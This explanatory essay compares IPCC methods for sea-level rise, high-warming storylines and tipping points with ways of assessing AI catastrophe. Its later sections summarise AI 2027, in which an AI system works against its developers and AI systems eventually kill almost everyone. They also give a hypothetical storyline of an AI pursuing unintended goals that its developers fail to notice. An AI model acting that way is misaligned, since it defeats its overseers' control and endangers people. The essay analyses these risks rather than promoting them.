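Van de Wal and colleagues then had to decide how to add the contributions. The high-end values can be added directly if every contribution is high at the same time. If the contributions vary independently, the high-end total is lower, because a high value for one will often coincide with a middling value for another. They thought the truth lay between these two cases and reported both. Their upper figures appear here beside AR6's.

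| Case | Van de Wal and colleagues | AR6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2100, very high emissions | up to 1.6 m | 1.6 m (83rd percentile), 2.3 m (95th) |
| 2300, very high emissions | up to 10.4 m | 1.7–6.8 m, or up to 16 m with ice-cliff collapse |
| 2100, low emissions | up to 0.9 m | 0.32–0.62 m (likely range) |
| 2300, low emissions | up to 2.5 m | 0.3–3.1 m |

The two figures of 1.6 metres measure different things, so they do not confirm each other. Van de Wal and colleagues meant theirs as a plausible worst case for planners with little tolerance for risk. In AR6, the experts' distribution gives about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 1.6 metres. AR6's worst case is 2.3 metres, which is 0.7 metres higher than theirs. Two careful groups looking at much the same evidence could thus differ by that much about how bad 2100 might be, so anyone who quotes a magnitude from either should explain how it was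 derived.

### Evidence on ice cliffs since AR6

Since AR6, researchers have learned most about marine ice-cliff instability, the process for which the report had the least evidence. Crawford, Benn and colleagues (2021), in *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling shows mixed-mode ice-cliff failure*, simulated in detail how ice cliffs break and derived a conservative retreat rate that ice-sheet models could use. Three of them later joined a team that tested the instability hypothesis on West Antarctica, where the danger is thought to be greatest.

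In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) put a physically based rule for cliff retreat into three ice-sheet models. All earlier projections with cliff collapse had come from a single model with a simpler rule. According to Dartmouth College's *Modeling study finds highest prediction of sea-level rise unlikely* (2024), they simulated Thwaites Glacier for 100 years after the sudden loss of its ice shelf, and runaway cliff collapse never began. Without its shelf, the glacier flowed faster towards the sea, which stretched and thinned the ice at its edge, so the cliffs became lower and less likely to break.

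This is strong evidence against the fastest version of the hypothesis, because the researchers removed the ice shelf in their models and so did not depend on a forecast of when it will break up. But the evidence covers only one region and one century. The researchers agreed that cliffs above a certain height collapse, and disputed only the speed. Their models still showed Thwaites retreating rapidly, and Goldberg expected the glacier to retreat unstably in the coming centuries through marine ice sheet instability.

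Observations followed in 2026. Caroline Needell, Catherine Walker and Jeremy Bassis used satellite measurements from 2019 to 2023 to survey more than 15,000 Antarctic ice cliffs (SciTechDaily, *Something Unexpected Is Happening to Antarctica's Collapsing Ice Cliffs*). The average cliff was only about 30 metres tall. They looked closely at four of the tallest, which were around 100 metres high, including one of 127 metres. These cliffs collapsed and the ice retreated faster than models had predicted, but then the retreat stopped and the ice spread out towards the sea again. The cliffs tended to stabilise where the ground beneath them rose, and the taller ones also thinned faster.

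The runaway sequence did not happen, which agrees with the simulations of Thwaites. But tall cliffs failed faster than expected, so models could underestimate the early stages of a collapse. In a Polish report on the study, Geekweek's *Naukowcy zbadali tysiące lodowych klifów. Wyniki mogą zmienić prognozy*, the researchers caution that every known episode of rapid retreat has been short, but this may change as warming disturbs the ice sheets more. Four cliffs over four years is also a small sample. And a rise in the bed can stop a glacier only if there is one in its path, whereas the bed behind Thwaites slopes down.

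The outlook for the ice shelves has hardly improved. CBS News' *Abrupt Antarctic climate shifts could lead to "catastrophic consequences for generations"* (2025) describes a review in *Nature* that found overwhelming evidence of an abrupt shift in Antarctic sea ice, whose edge has retreated by about 120 kilometres on average since 2014. Fox-Kemper and colleagues had medium confidence that losing sea ice eventually speeds the loss of nearby ice shelves, partly because it exposes them to ocean swell. The review's finding is therefore relevant to the trigger for both instabilities, but it adds no new evidence about what happens after a shelf is gone.

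If AR7 accepts the newer results on ice cliffs, AR6's figure of 5 metres by 2150 looks the most likely to need revision, since it came from the ice-cliff model. The 1.6 metres for 2100 is less affected because it came from the experts, although some of them may have had ice cliffs in mind when they answered. The likely range needs no correction on this account. Keeping it separate from these figures lets scientists revise their view of a speculative process without changing the numbers that most people use.

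### Would the same separation work for AI?

People assessing AI could copy this arrangement. They could give a range for trends they can measure, such as the length of tasks AI systems complete or the computing power used to train them. Separately, they could describe outcomes that depend on poorly understood processes, such as how a system would behave once its overseers could no longer check its work. They would not have to combine both into one probability.

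The first difficulty is deciding what deserves a range. AR6's likely range rests on an understanding of why the sea rises, whereas a trend in AI capabilities is mostly a line through past results. As a check, Fox-Kemper and colleagues extended the rate and acceleration of sea-level rise that satellites had measured since 1993, which gave 0.69–0.77 metres by 2100. The middle of that range is close to their median for very high emissions, but their likely range for those emissions is almost five times as wide. Extending a trend accounts for uncertainty in the measurements but not for the possibility that the causes will change. An assessor who did this for AI would get a range that looks precise but is too narrow, and would need to widen it by judgement or state that it assumes the trend continues.

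It is also unclear what quantity a range for AI catastrophe would measure. AR6 could put ordinary and extraordinary causes of sea-level rise on one scale, because a metre of rise from warmer water floods the same streets as a metre from Antarctica. AI catastrophe has no such scale. Task length measures what systems can do, and no formula converts it into harm. Counting deaths would work for an AI-assisted pandemic, but a permanent loss of human control that killed nobody would count as zero. Small accidents also don't add up to extinction the way millimetres add up to metres. The causes of a system giving a patient the wrong dose may have almost nothing in common with the causes of a system escaping human control.

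AI capability is more like temperature than sea level, because it drives the harm and assessors can measure it somewhat better than the harm itself. AR6 used one set of temperature projections to drive its sea level estimates and found that the poorly understood processes mattered mainly at high warming. AI assessors could likewise give a range for capabilities and describe which grave outcomes they could not exclude at each level. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came close to this when it gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress.

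Even so, the separate statement about AI catastrophe would tell readers less than AR6's statement about sea level did. AR6's figure of "approaching 2 metres" came from methods that could have produced 1.2 metres or 4, and a coastal engineer would have reacted differently to each. In a statement about AI, whoever chooses to discuss "human extinction" has already fixed the size of the outcome. The statement would have to inform readers about other things, such as the capabilities the outcome requires, the safeguards that would have to fail and how soon it could happen. AR6 could also say that high sea levels are a matter of time, whereas AI catastrophe may never happen.

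Expert judgement doesn't solve this problem. AR6 gave low confidence to a formal exercise in which ice specialists estimated a physical quantity. The AI Impacts survey asked a broad group of researchers about an unprecedented event and did not weight their answers by their accuracy on test questions. By AR6's standard, the survey's results belong with the low-confidence material, however many people took part.

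Van de Wal and colleagues, who worked with about ten practitioners as well as scientists, warned that people who plan for sea level rise will assume that IPCC projections cover all the major uncertainties, even where the IPCC explicitly states what it has excluded. They offered this as professional experience with climate readers and did not test it. It is still a reason to worry about AI, where the misreading would be harder to prevent. The IPCC could draw dashed lines for higher sea levels on the same axes as its likely range, so anyone who looked at the chart would see that the sea might rise further. Human extinction cannot be plotted on the same axes as a range of AI task lengths. Someone who sees a careful chart of capabilities on one page and a paragraph about catastrophe on another may take the chart for the assessment and the paragraph for speculation. Others may make the opposite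 mistake and treat a steep, well-measured trend as evidence that the catastrophe is coming. An assessor who publishes a range for AI and keeps catastrophe out of it should label the range with the quantity it covers and state beside it that it is not a range of possible harm.

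## Storylines of high warming and of AI development

Fox-Kemper and colleagues used a storyline to explain how several processes might combine to raise sea level far above the likely range. AR6 also used a storyline for temperature, whose probabilities scientists know much better. Since then, researchers have written storylines for the United Kingdom, and forecasters have published detailed accounts of how AI might develop.

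### What a storyline is

The AR6 glossary defines a physical climate storyline as a self-consistent and plausible unfolding of a trajectory of the climate system, or of a weather or climate event. The definition comes from *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018), which asks what would drive the events and whether those drivers are plausible, without assessing the probability of the sequence in advance.

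One example of a storyline starts with a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and two days later a warm front brought very moist air. Rain and melting snow caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Nobody had forecast this, because the weather models missed a local air current that concentrated the rain on one side of a valley. A scientist can turn this event into a storyline of the future by asking what the same weather would do in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture, and such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground may absorb less water. Local authorities can use this storyline to plan a dam without knowing how likely the same sequence of fronts is to happen again.

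A storyline describes what would follow if certain things happened, whereas a forecast describes what to expect, usually with a probability. Emissions scenarios are also conditional, but they deal with uncertainty about what people will choose to do. Shepherd and colleagues' storylines take the emissions as given and deal with how the climate responds. Confusingly, climate researchers also use "storylines" for the social and economic narratives behind the emissions scenarios.

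A storyline is also different from a worst case. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) includes a map that shows, for every point on the globe, a high value from the models' range of rainfall changes. The IPCC warns that the map as a whole is not a physically plausible pattern, because the values at different points come from different simulations. The map is therefore not a storyline, although a water company could use the value for its own region as a local worst case.

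### AR6's high-warming storyline

AR6 based its high-warming storyline on the top of the very likely range for each emissions scenario. IPCC's *High-warming storylines for changes in annual mean temperature* gives the figures for 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014. The last column converts the storyline figures to an 1850–1900 baseline.

| Emissions | Best estimate | Storyline | Storyline, relative to 1850–1900 |
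|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9°C | 1.5°C | 2.4°C |
| Very high | 3.5°C | 4.8°C | 5.7°C |

The low-emissions row may matter more to governments. Even if the world cut emissions enough to expect less than 2°C of warming, it could still end up well above 2°C if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

Warming of 4.8°C would require a very sensitive climate. Such a climate should already have warmed more than ours has, so something must have held the warming back. This could be strong cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight, or an unusual pattern of sea surface temperatures. Clouds would also have to amplify warming strongly, and scientists' reconstructions of past climates would have to be substantially wrong. The IPCC judged each of these conditions unlikely or very unlikely but did not rule any of them out. This explanation makes 4.8°C part of a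 storyline rather than just a number from the end of a range. Scientists can also use it to identify evidence that would make the storyline more or less credible, such as better measurements of how much aerosols have cooled the planet.

This storyline has a rough probability, unlike a storyline in Shepherd and colleagues' sense. The IPCC calls warming above the very likely range "by definition extremely unlikely", meaning a chance below 5%. Like the 5% for a climate sensitivity above 5°C, this figure assumes that the probability of falling outside the range is split evenly between its two ends. It applies only to the global temperature. AR6 gives no probability for the particular combination of aerosols, clouds and mistaken reconstructions, or for the regional climates that would result.

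### From a global figure to a regional pattern

Nobody experiences the global average, so the IPCC used two methods to work out what the storyline would mean for different regions.

The first method, called pattern scaling, starts from the average of all the models and multiplies the change everywhere by the same factor:

warming at a place in the storyline = warming there in the best estimate × (global warming in the storyline ÷ global warming in the best estimate).

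Under very high emissions the factor is 4.8 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.37, so a place that would warm by 5°C in the best estimate would warm by about 6.9°C in the storyline. Under low emissions the factor is 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.67. The calculation assumes that extra warming changes the size of the pattern but not its shape. That assumption works well for small amounts of warming, but the IPCC notes that it is hard to test at higher levels.

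The second method avoids this assumption by averaging the five models whose global warming comes closest to the top of the very likely range, so the pattern of warming can change shape. Under low emissions, these models show less warming than the best estimate in parts of the North Atlantic and a larger area of cooling, but more warming over much of the tropical Pacific and around Antarctica. The two methods would therefore give a planner in a country bordering the North Atlantic different projections, although both start from the same global figure.

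The methods give more similar results under very high emissions. Amazonia and most land outside the tropics would warm by more than 6°C relative to 1995–2014, and large parts of the Arctic by more than 10°C. The methods still differ on whether the extra warming would be greatest over land inside or outside the tropics. The five models are also not fully independent, since two are versions of one American model and two of one French model.

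The IPCC also averaged a few models whose warming exceeds the very likely range. Under very high emissions, parts of Amazonia warm by more than 8°C in these models. All of them tend to overestimate past warming, which is a good reason to doubt their projections, but some reproduce other features of today's climate well.

Changes in rainfall are harder to summarise. In the storyline for very high emissions, annual rainfall rises by more than 30% in many regions north of 50°N and, depending on the season, falls by more than 30% around the Mediterranean. Elsewhere the models can differ even on the direction of change. Over parts of Australia, India and West Africa, some of the five high-warming models project more rain and others less, and these changes partly cancel in the average. The average of all the models therefore shows a smaller area of drying than most of the individual models do.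 Shepherd and colleagues had warned that averaging can produce a muted response that matches no simulation. By their standard, a single high-warming simulation would make a better storyline than the average of five, because its droughts and floods would all belong to the same simulated climate.

The *High-warming storylines* figure in the Technical Summary of the IPCC's AR6 shows only the averaged models for the two high-warming cases. Readers who look only at that figure cannot tell that another reasonable method gave a different pattern.

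### The 2026 revision of the highest emissions

The storyline's 4.8°C also depends on an emissions scenario that researchers have since abandoned. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (April 2026) set out the scenarios that climate models will run for AR7. They wrote that the emissions in AR6's very high scenario "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Their new High scenario assumes that governments roll back their climate policies and sets emissions as high as they considered plausible.

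*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) runs the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes in the new High scenario, against about 126 billion in the old one. The table gives the paper's estimates of warming in 2100 relative to 1850–1900, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Scenario | Warming in 2100 |
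|---|---|
| AR6, very high emissions | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2°C) |
| New High | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C) |
| AR6, low emissions | 1.8°C |
| New Low | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7°C) |

The top of the new High range is slightly below the middle of the old one. But the revision concerns only what people are likely to emit. The climate is no less sensitive than it was in 2021, and the low-emissions storyline barely changes. High-warming storylines have become more important in one respect, because 4°C of warming under the new scenario requires the climate to respond more strongly than expected. Under the old scenario, 4°C was below the central estimate, so it required no unusual response. WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* points out that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

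Hausfather's figures are provisional because the full climate models have only begun their runs. Most of those runs will calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, whereas earlier models used concentrations set in advance. The projections will therefore include uncertainty about how much carbon forests, soils and oceans absorb, which could widen the ranges.

Only part of the change reflects progress in reducing emissions. Hausfather estimates that the old scenario leads to about 1.7°C more warming than current policies do, and attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to such progress. The rest arose because the old scenario was never a likely future, although people often read it as one. Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their new scenarios. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and accept that the future could fall outside their range. But they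 define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so calling a scenario plausible is still a weak claim about its probability.

### Storylines for the United Kingdom

AR6's storylines described the whole planet, but a water company or a city council needs more local ones. In December 2025, Arnell, Hawkins and colleagues, including Shepherd, published a set for British planners in *High-Impact Low-Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*. They combined observations, historical experience, model simulations and theory, and consulted the people who would use the results. Each storyline has a narrative of causes and effects, and illustrative numbers that scientists can revise without rewriting the narrative.

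Six storylines cover changes up to 2100. In one, Arnell and colleagues assume that the AMOC begins to collapse in 2030, and that by 2050 the UK is 5–6°C colder than it would otherwise have been, with 25–35% less summer rain. In another, a tropical volcano erupts on the scale of Tambora in 1815. The UK cools by up to 2.5°C within nine months, and the effect fades over five years. In a third, countries clean up air pollution faster than expected. With fewer aerosols to reflect sunlight, the UK warms by up to an extra 0.75°C around 2040. The sea level storyline uses the 95th percentile of AR6's high-end projections, which is 2.0–2.2 metres around the British coast by 2100.

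Planners can add most of these changes to the standard climate projection they already use. They can also combine storylines, such as a volcanic eruption after an AMOC collapse. The storylines include dates because an engineer calculating whether a reservoir would cope needs a starting year. The team does not expect the AMOC to start collapsing in 2030, the year used in the storyline.

Arnell and colleagues give no likelihoods because of deep uncertainty about the drivers, and they describe the storylines only as physically plausible. Their title still includes "low-likelihood", which could cause the misunderstanding that led the Met Office to advise against the term. They intend the storylines for stress testing. Several British government agencies already ask developers to consider a "credible maximum scenario" for projects whose failure would be extremely serious, but few such scenarios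 existed except for sea level.

The team also wrote storylines for extreme months and seasons, such as a month with three times the normal rainfall. It built these in the opposite order, first using weather records and simulations to find how extreme a month could plausibly be, and then adding a "backstory" about the jet stream and air pressure to explain it. This order is reasonable when long records can set the size of the extreme. Without such records, a writer who starts from a dramatic ending can nearly always invent a backstory that leads to it.

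### AI 2027 and the scenarios for 2030

The best-known narrative of AI catastrophe is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes the coming years almost month by month. A fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up its research, and by late 2027 the systems far surpass human experts. Staff then find evidence that the latest system is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to carry on. In one ending, the company races ahead of its Chinese rival and the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can understand and control them, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

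*AI 2027* resembles a storyline in that its events follow from one another and its supplements explain the assumptions about computing power, the pace of research and the goals the AI systems acquire. But Kokotajlo and colleagues presented it as their best guess about the future, and Shepherd and colleagues say that a storyline is not a prediction. The main narrative is therefore a forecast written as a story. The two endings are closer to storylines, because each describes what would follow from a different decision by the committee.

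A forecast can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If everything continued at 65%, an event the story placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. This estimate is only a rough guide, since the grading covered a single year and the story's most dramatic changes come later. A true storyline can't be tested in this way. For example, Arnell and colleagues would not be wrong if the AMOC had not begun to collapse by the end of 2030.

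They also added a note to the scenario explaining that they had considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a probability of 15% and every other year less, 2027 is the best single guess but will probably be wrong. Readers who took the title as a firm prediction had missed this distinction, which is very easy to overlook in a month-by-month story.

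The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes three plausible paths for the overall pace of AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because developers run short of data or electricity. It could also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues don't present any of these paths as the expected future, and they say little about what would happen along the way. Like emissions scenarios, the paths are assumptions on which other statements can depend.

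| Account | Describes a sequence of causes and effects | Presented as a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AR6's high-warming storyline | Yes | No |
| UK storyline of AMOC collapse | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027*, main narrative | Yes | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, each ending | Yes | No, it depends on a decision |
| Paths to 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Hardly | No |

Of the AI examples, only the endings of *AI 2027* come close to meeting the definition, and they begin where a forecast ends. An assessment could assume a path such as rapid progress and write several storylines within it, just as AR6 described a sensitive climate within each emissions scenario. It would have to separate human decisions from the behaviour of AI systems more clearly than *AI 2027* does. When researchers lowered their expectations for emissions, they did not have to change their view of climate sensitivity, because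 the two were separate. Likewise, if a government passes a strict AI law, readers of a storyline should be able to tell which parts the law affects.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

One objection to storylines is that people find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though adding detail cannot make it more probable. Psychologists call the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it on professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and such a suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every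 future that fits the second description also fits the first.

A storyline of AI catastrophe could have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has three steps:

1. AI systems take over most AI research by 2030. Probability: 40%.
2. Given that, one of them pursues goals its developers did not intend. Probability: 30%.
3. Given both, the developers fail to notice in time to stop it. Probability: 25%.

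The first step alone has a probability of 40%. The first two together have a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, and all three have a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 3%. Each step makes the next easier to imagine, so a reader may finish the story thinking it quite likely, although the full story is less than a tenth as probable as the first step. If the writer adds the name of the company and the month of the disaster, the story becomes more vivid but even less probable.

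Leaving out the probability doesn't solve this, because readers will form their own impression of it. Shepherd and colleagues defend vividness by arguing that people underestimate dangers they have never experienced. They point to New York, where a 1995 report warned that a hurricane could flood the subway. In 2009 the city still opened a new station at South Ferry, costing about $550 million, without substantial flood defences. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. Studies that simulated particular storms did influence the emergency plans, and transit staff removed signalling equipment from tunnels before the water arrived. Shepherd and colleagues think this may have allowed most of the subway to reopen in a week rather than a month.

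The example supports using storylines for preparation, but the city was in danger and did later flood, so the example cannot show whether stories correct people's sense of risk or make them overestimate it. Experts disagree so much about the probability of AI catastrophe that nobody could tell which had happened in that case.

An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If there were five mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 15%. A sceptic who shows that the details of *AI 2027* are improbable has therefore shown little about AI catastrophe in general, and a reader who finds the scenario convincing has been convinced of only one route. Shepherd and colleagues typically consider several storylines, which is especially sensible for AI. Readers who see three different routes to the same outcome are less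 likely to mistake any of them for a forecast, though they may still overestimate the probability of all three.

### Checking a story without physical laws

The more serious objection is that scientists can check climate storylines against physics, but have no comparable laws for predicting how an AI system with unfamiliar abilities would behave or how a company would respond to a warning from its own staff. In the climate, energy must balance and warmer air holds more water vapour, and a model that warms too fast will fail to reproduce the warming of the past century. The IPCC could therefore say exactly which unlikely conditions 4.8°C would require.

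The contrast is real, but it overstates how secure the climate storylines are. The IPCC's two methods gave different patterns around the North Atlantic, and the IPCC could not easily test its scaling at high levels of warming. In one of the UK storylines, rapid Arctic warming weakens the winter jet stream, although Arnell and colleagues acknowledge considerable scientific controversy about that effect. Physics also cannot predict how much coal people will burn, so Van Vuuren and colleagues had to judge their emissions scenarios by limits such as how fast countries can build new technology. An AI storyline has to respect similar limits, and readers can reject one that needs more chips or electricity than anyone could supply by its stated date.

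Writers can also check whether the social parts of a story fit together. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends a method called cross-impact balance and applies it to the shift away from fossil fuels. Experts list the main factors, give each a few possible states, and score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total score, given the states of the others.

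Suppose an AI storyline combines intense competition between companies, a serious accident and light government oversight. Experts might judge that competition favors light oversight by 2 points and that the accident favors strict oversight by 3. Strict oversight then scores higher, so the storyline is inconsistent by one point. Its writer must change the ending or explain why the government did not tighten oversight after the accident. This check catches a common fault in disaster stories, in which everyone ignores the warnings for no plausible reason.

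The check is no more reliable than the scores, which are opinions. Ross warns against treating the results as if they came from a tested model. His paper has not been peer reviewed, and its worked example uses scores from AI-simulated expert panels. Consistency is also a weak test, because a story can be consistent and still be wrong about how AI systems work.

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection prepares for technical and social threats as well as natural ones, so it too must assess some threats without physical laws to rely on. According to Shepherd and colleagues, storylines like the ones it uses can include a plain statement of plausibility, such as that at least one similar event has already occurred somewhere in the world. An AI assessment could label each step of a storyline by whether it has happened in ordinary use, only in a test, or never. In most storylines of AI catastrophe,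 the early steps would have some precedent and the last would have none. Calling the last step "plausible" would therefore be a weaker claim than calling 4.8°C of warming plausible, and the assessment should note this where that step appears.

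## Tipping points and irreversible change

Many storylines of climate or AI catastrophe include a moment after which nobody can undo what has happened. Climate scientists often call this a tipping point. AR6's glossary defines one as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". Because the definition says "often", a change can qualify without being abrupt or irreversible, though readers may assume otherwise.

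### Four properties behind one term

People who speak of a tipping point may have any of four properties in mind:

- a threshold, meaning a level of warming, or of some other cause, beyond which the system behaves differently in the long run;
- self-reinforcing change, in which a change causes more change in the same direction;
- abruptness, meaning change that is fast by some standard;
- irreversibility, meaning that the system does not return to its former state when the cause goes away.

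Abruptness, self-reinforcement and irreversibility do not always occur together. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the loss of an ice sheet is self-reinforcing and irreversible but too slow to be abrupt on human timescales. Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature, yet it shrinks in proportion to the warming, and its decline seems to be neither self-reinforcing nor irreversible.

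Change can also be abrupt or irreversible without tipping. Börner and Dijkstra (2026) note in their preprint *To tip or not to tip* that a system with no threshold can look irreversible if it responds slowly, much as a heavy pan stays hot after the cook turns off the stove. A sudden change may also be an ordinary response to a sudden cause.

Participants at the Paris workshop of November 2025 tried to separate these properties. AR6 had defined an abrupt change as one much faster than the typical rate of change in the system's history. According to WCRP and IPCC, participants found "typical" ambiguous and thought that records of the past might be too sparse for the comparison. They proposed instead to call a change abrupt if it accelerates out of proportion to whatever is driving it. The choice of definition matters for ice sheets. Börner and Dijkstra observe that today's ice loss may be fast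 compared with changes over thousands of years, but not compared with the current change in its driver.

The participants focused on the system that tips rather than the tipping point itself. They proposed the term "tipping element" or "tipping system" for a part of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing changes once it crosses a critical threshold, if those changes are abrupt, irreversible on human timescales, or both. This definition requires self-reinforcement, which AR6's did not, and gives irreversibility a timescale. But the participants left others to define "human timescales". If an ocean current took 200 years to recover, a city planner would consider its loss irreversible, but a geologist would not.

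The WCRP is also preparing an assessment of tipping points, with a looser working definition. A large component of the Earth system counts as a tipping system if it has at least one of several listed traits. One is a long delay between when a change becomes unavoidable and when its full effects appear. Another is deep uncertainty about the likelihood or size of the impacts. Read literally, the definition would let a system qualify merely because scientists understand it poorly.

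According to *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025), crossing a threshold does not automatically commit a system to tip, because the outcome also depends on how long the system stays beyond it. A system can also tip without its external cause crossing a threshold, if that cause changes too quickly for the system to adjust or if random fluctuations push the system over. Similarly, a canoe that stays upright when a passenger leans out slowly may capsize if the passenger leans out quickly or a wave hits it.

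### How IPCC reports described an AMOC collapse

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. Warming and fresh water from melting ice make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks and the circulation weakens. A weaker circulation then carries less salt north, which makes the water there lighter still. If this feedback becomes strong enough, the circulation could collapse. Geological records show that it has collapsed before, during and just after past ice ages.

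Until AR6, the IPCC gave a likelihood for a collapse this century.

| IPCC report | Abrupt AMOC collapse before 2100 |
|---|---|
| Fourth Assessment Report (2007) | Very unlikely |
| Fifth Assessment Report (2013) | Very unlikely |
| Special report on the ocean and cryosphere (2019) | Very unlikely (medium confidence) |
| AR6 (2021) | Medium confidence that it will not happen |

The IPCC dropped "very unlikely" (at most 10%) mainly because of doubts about the models, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points*. The models tend to make the AMOC too stable, and they leave out meltwater from the Greenland ice sheet. If few simulations show a collapse, that may be because of these flaws rather than because the AMOC is stable.

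The change made AR6 more open about how much the earlier figure depended on the models, but a confidence rating doesn't give governments an upper limit, such as 10%, to weigh against the damage a collapse would do. The new wording reflected lower confidence in the evidence, though readers who compare the reports may conclude that a collapse has become more likely. Since the known faults make the models too stable, the true probability may well be higher than the models suggest, but AR6 did not estimate by how much.

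Readers who want a likelihood may use the one from an earlier assessment. For example, the summary by climatetippingpoints.info says AR6 judges a collapse before 2100 to be very unlikely, but the Summary for Policymakers gives only a confidence rating.

The 2019 wording gave both a probability and a warning about its basis. That works only if the authors can still defend the 10% limit. If they can't, they could report how many model simulations show a collapse before 2100 and explain why the models are probably too stable. This would tell readers more than "medium confidence" does, without requiring the authors to endorse a probability.

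### Model studies since AR6

The strongest case against an early collapse comes from *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker et al., 2025), which examined 34 climate models under extreme increases in greenhouse gases or in fresh water entering the North Atlantic. The AMOC weakened in all of them but did not collapse, because winds over the Southern Ocean continued to draw deep water to the surface. This physical explanation is better evidence than a count of simulations. But the models might share a fault, which was the concern behind AR6's lower confidence. At the Paris workshop, the ocean scientist Thomas Frölicher also reported that current models project a weakening this century and that a collapse is unlikely.

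The AMOC does collapse in other simulations. Börner and Dijkstra analysed runs of the Community Earth System Model, an American climate model, in which the AMOC initially carried about 17 million cubic metres of water per second. It recovered under intermediate emissions and collapsed under high ones.

To decide whether this was really tipping, they fitted a simple linear model to the run that recovered. In a linear model, twice the cause eventually produces twice the response. They then compared its predictions with the run that collapsed:

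residual = |AMOC strength in the simulation − strength predicted by the linear model|.

The residual grew to more than 5 million cubic metres per second and stayed large. They attributed the difference to the salt feedback, which an earlier study that Dijkstra co-wrote had found to drive an AMOC collapse in the same model. By their definition, a system tips only if it leaves its linear response, settles into a different regime, and does so because of a self-reinforcing process. The change need not be abrupt or irreversible.

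A second set of simulations had more fresh water entering the ocean, about 450,000 cubic metres per second, or roughly twice the flow of the Amazon. In these, the AMOC collapsed even under intermediate emissions, though not under low ones. Whether it collapsed also depended on how fast carbon dioxide rose. The AMOC survived a rise of 0.5 parts per million a year but collapsed at 2.5, which is close to the real rate in recent years.

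These runs are not forecasts, because they all come from one model and use a constant fresh water input that the researchers chose. The test's results also depend on the choice of linear model. In the second set, a version that allowed for swings over several decades misclassified some runs, while one that allowed for swings over centuries classified all four correctly. The runs do show that collapse need not happen at a single level of warming, because the outcome can depend on the rate of change and the state of the ocean.

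Kopp and colleagues note that in at least some climate models, the AMOC sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical greenhouse gas emissions. They contrast this with a 2022 review that placed the AMOC's threshold between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. Such a range suggests that there is a definite threshold that research could find. If the outcome depends on chance, scientists could not find a threshold temperature, but they could estimate the probability of collapse for each emissions path. Once they trusted their models enough to calculate it, a likelihood, which the IPCC declined to give in AR6, would be the most natural way to describe the risk.

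### Why early warnings are hard to read

Researchers have also looked for signs of an approaching collapse in measurements of the ocean. The usual method relies on the fact that a system near certain thresholds recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a disturbance fades at a rate λ per year, and random weather keeps adding new ones of typical strength σ. Then

variance = σ² ÷ 2λ

correlation between one year and the next = e^(−λ).

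If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the typical recovery time rises from 2 years to 10, the variance becomes five times as large, and the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. Rising variance and correlation together are therefore a possible early warning, and a researcher can extend the trend to estimate when λ will reach zero.

The calculation also shows why a short record is a handicap. Continuous direct measurements of the AMOC began only in the 2000s. If each disturbance takes 10 years to fade, two decades of data contain only about two independent ones, too few to estimate the variance reliably. WCRP and IPCC report that the AMOC varies so much from year to year and decade to decade that scientists cannot yet robustly determine its long-term trend.

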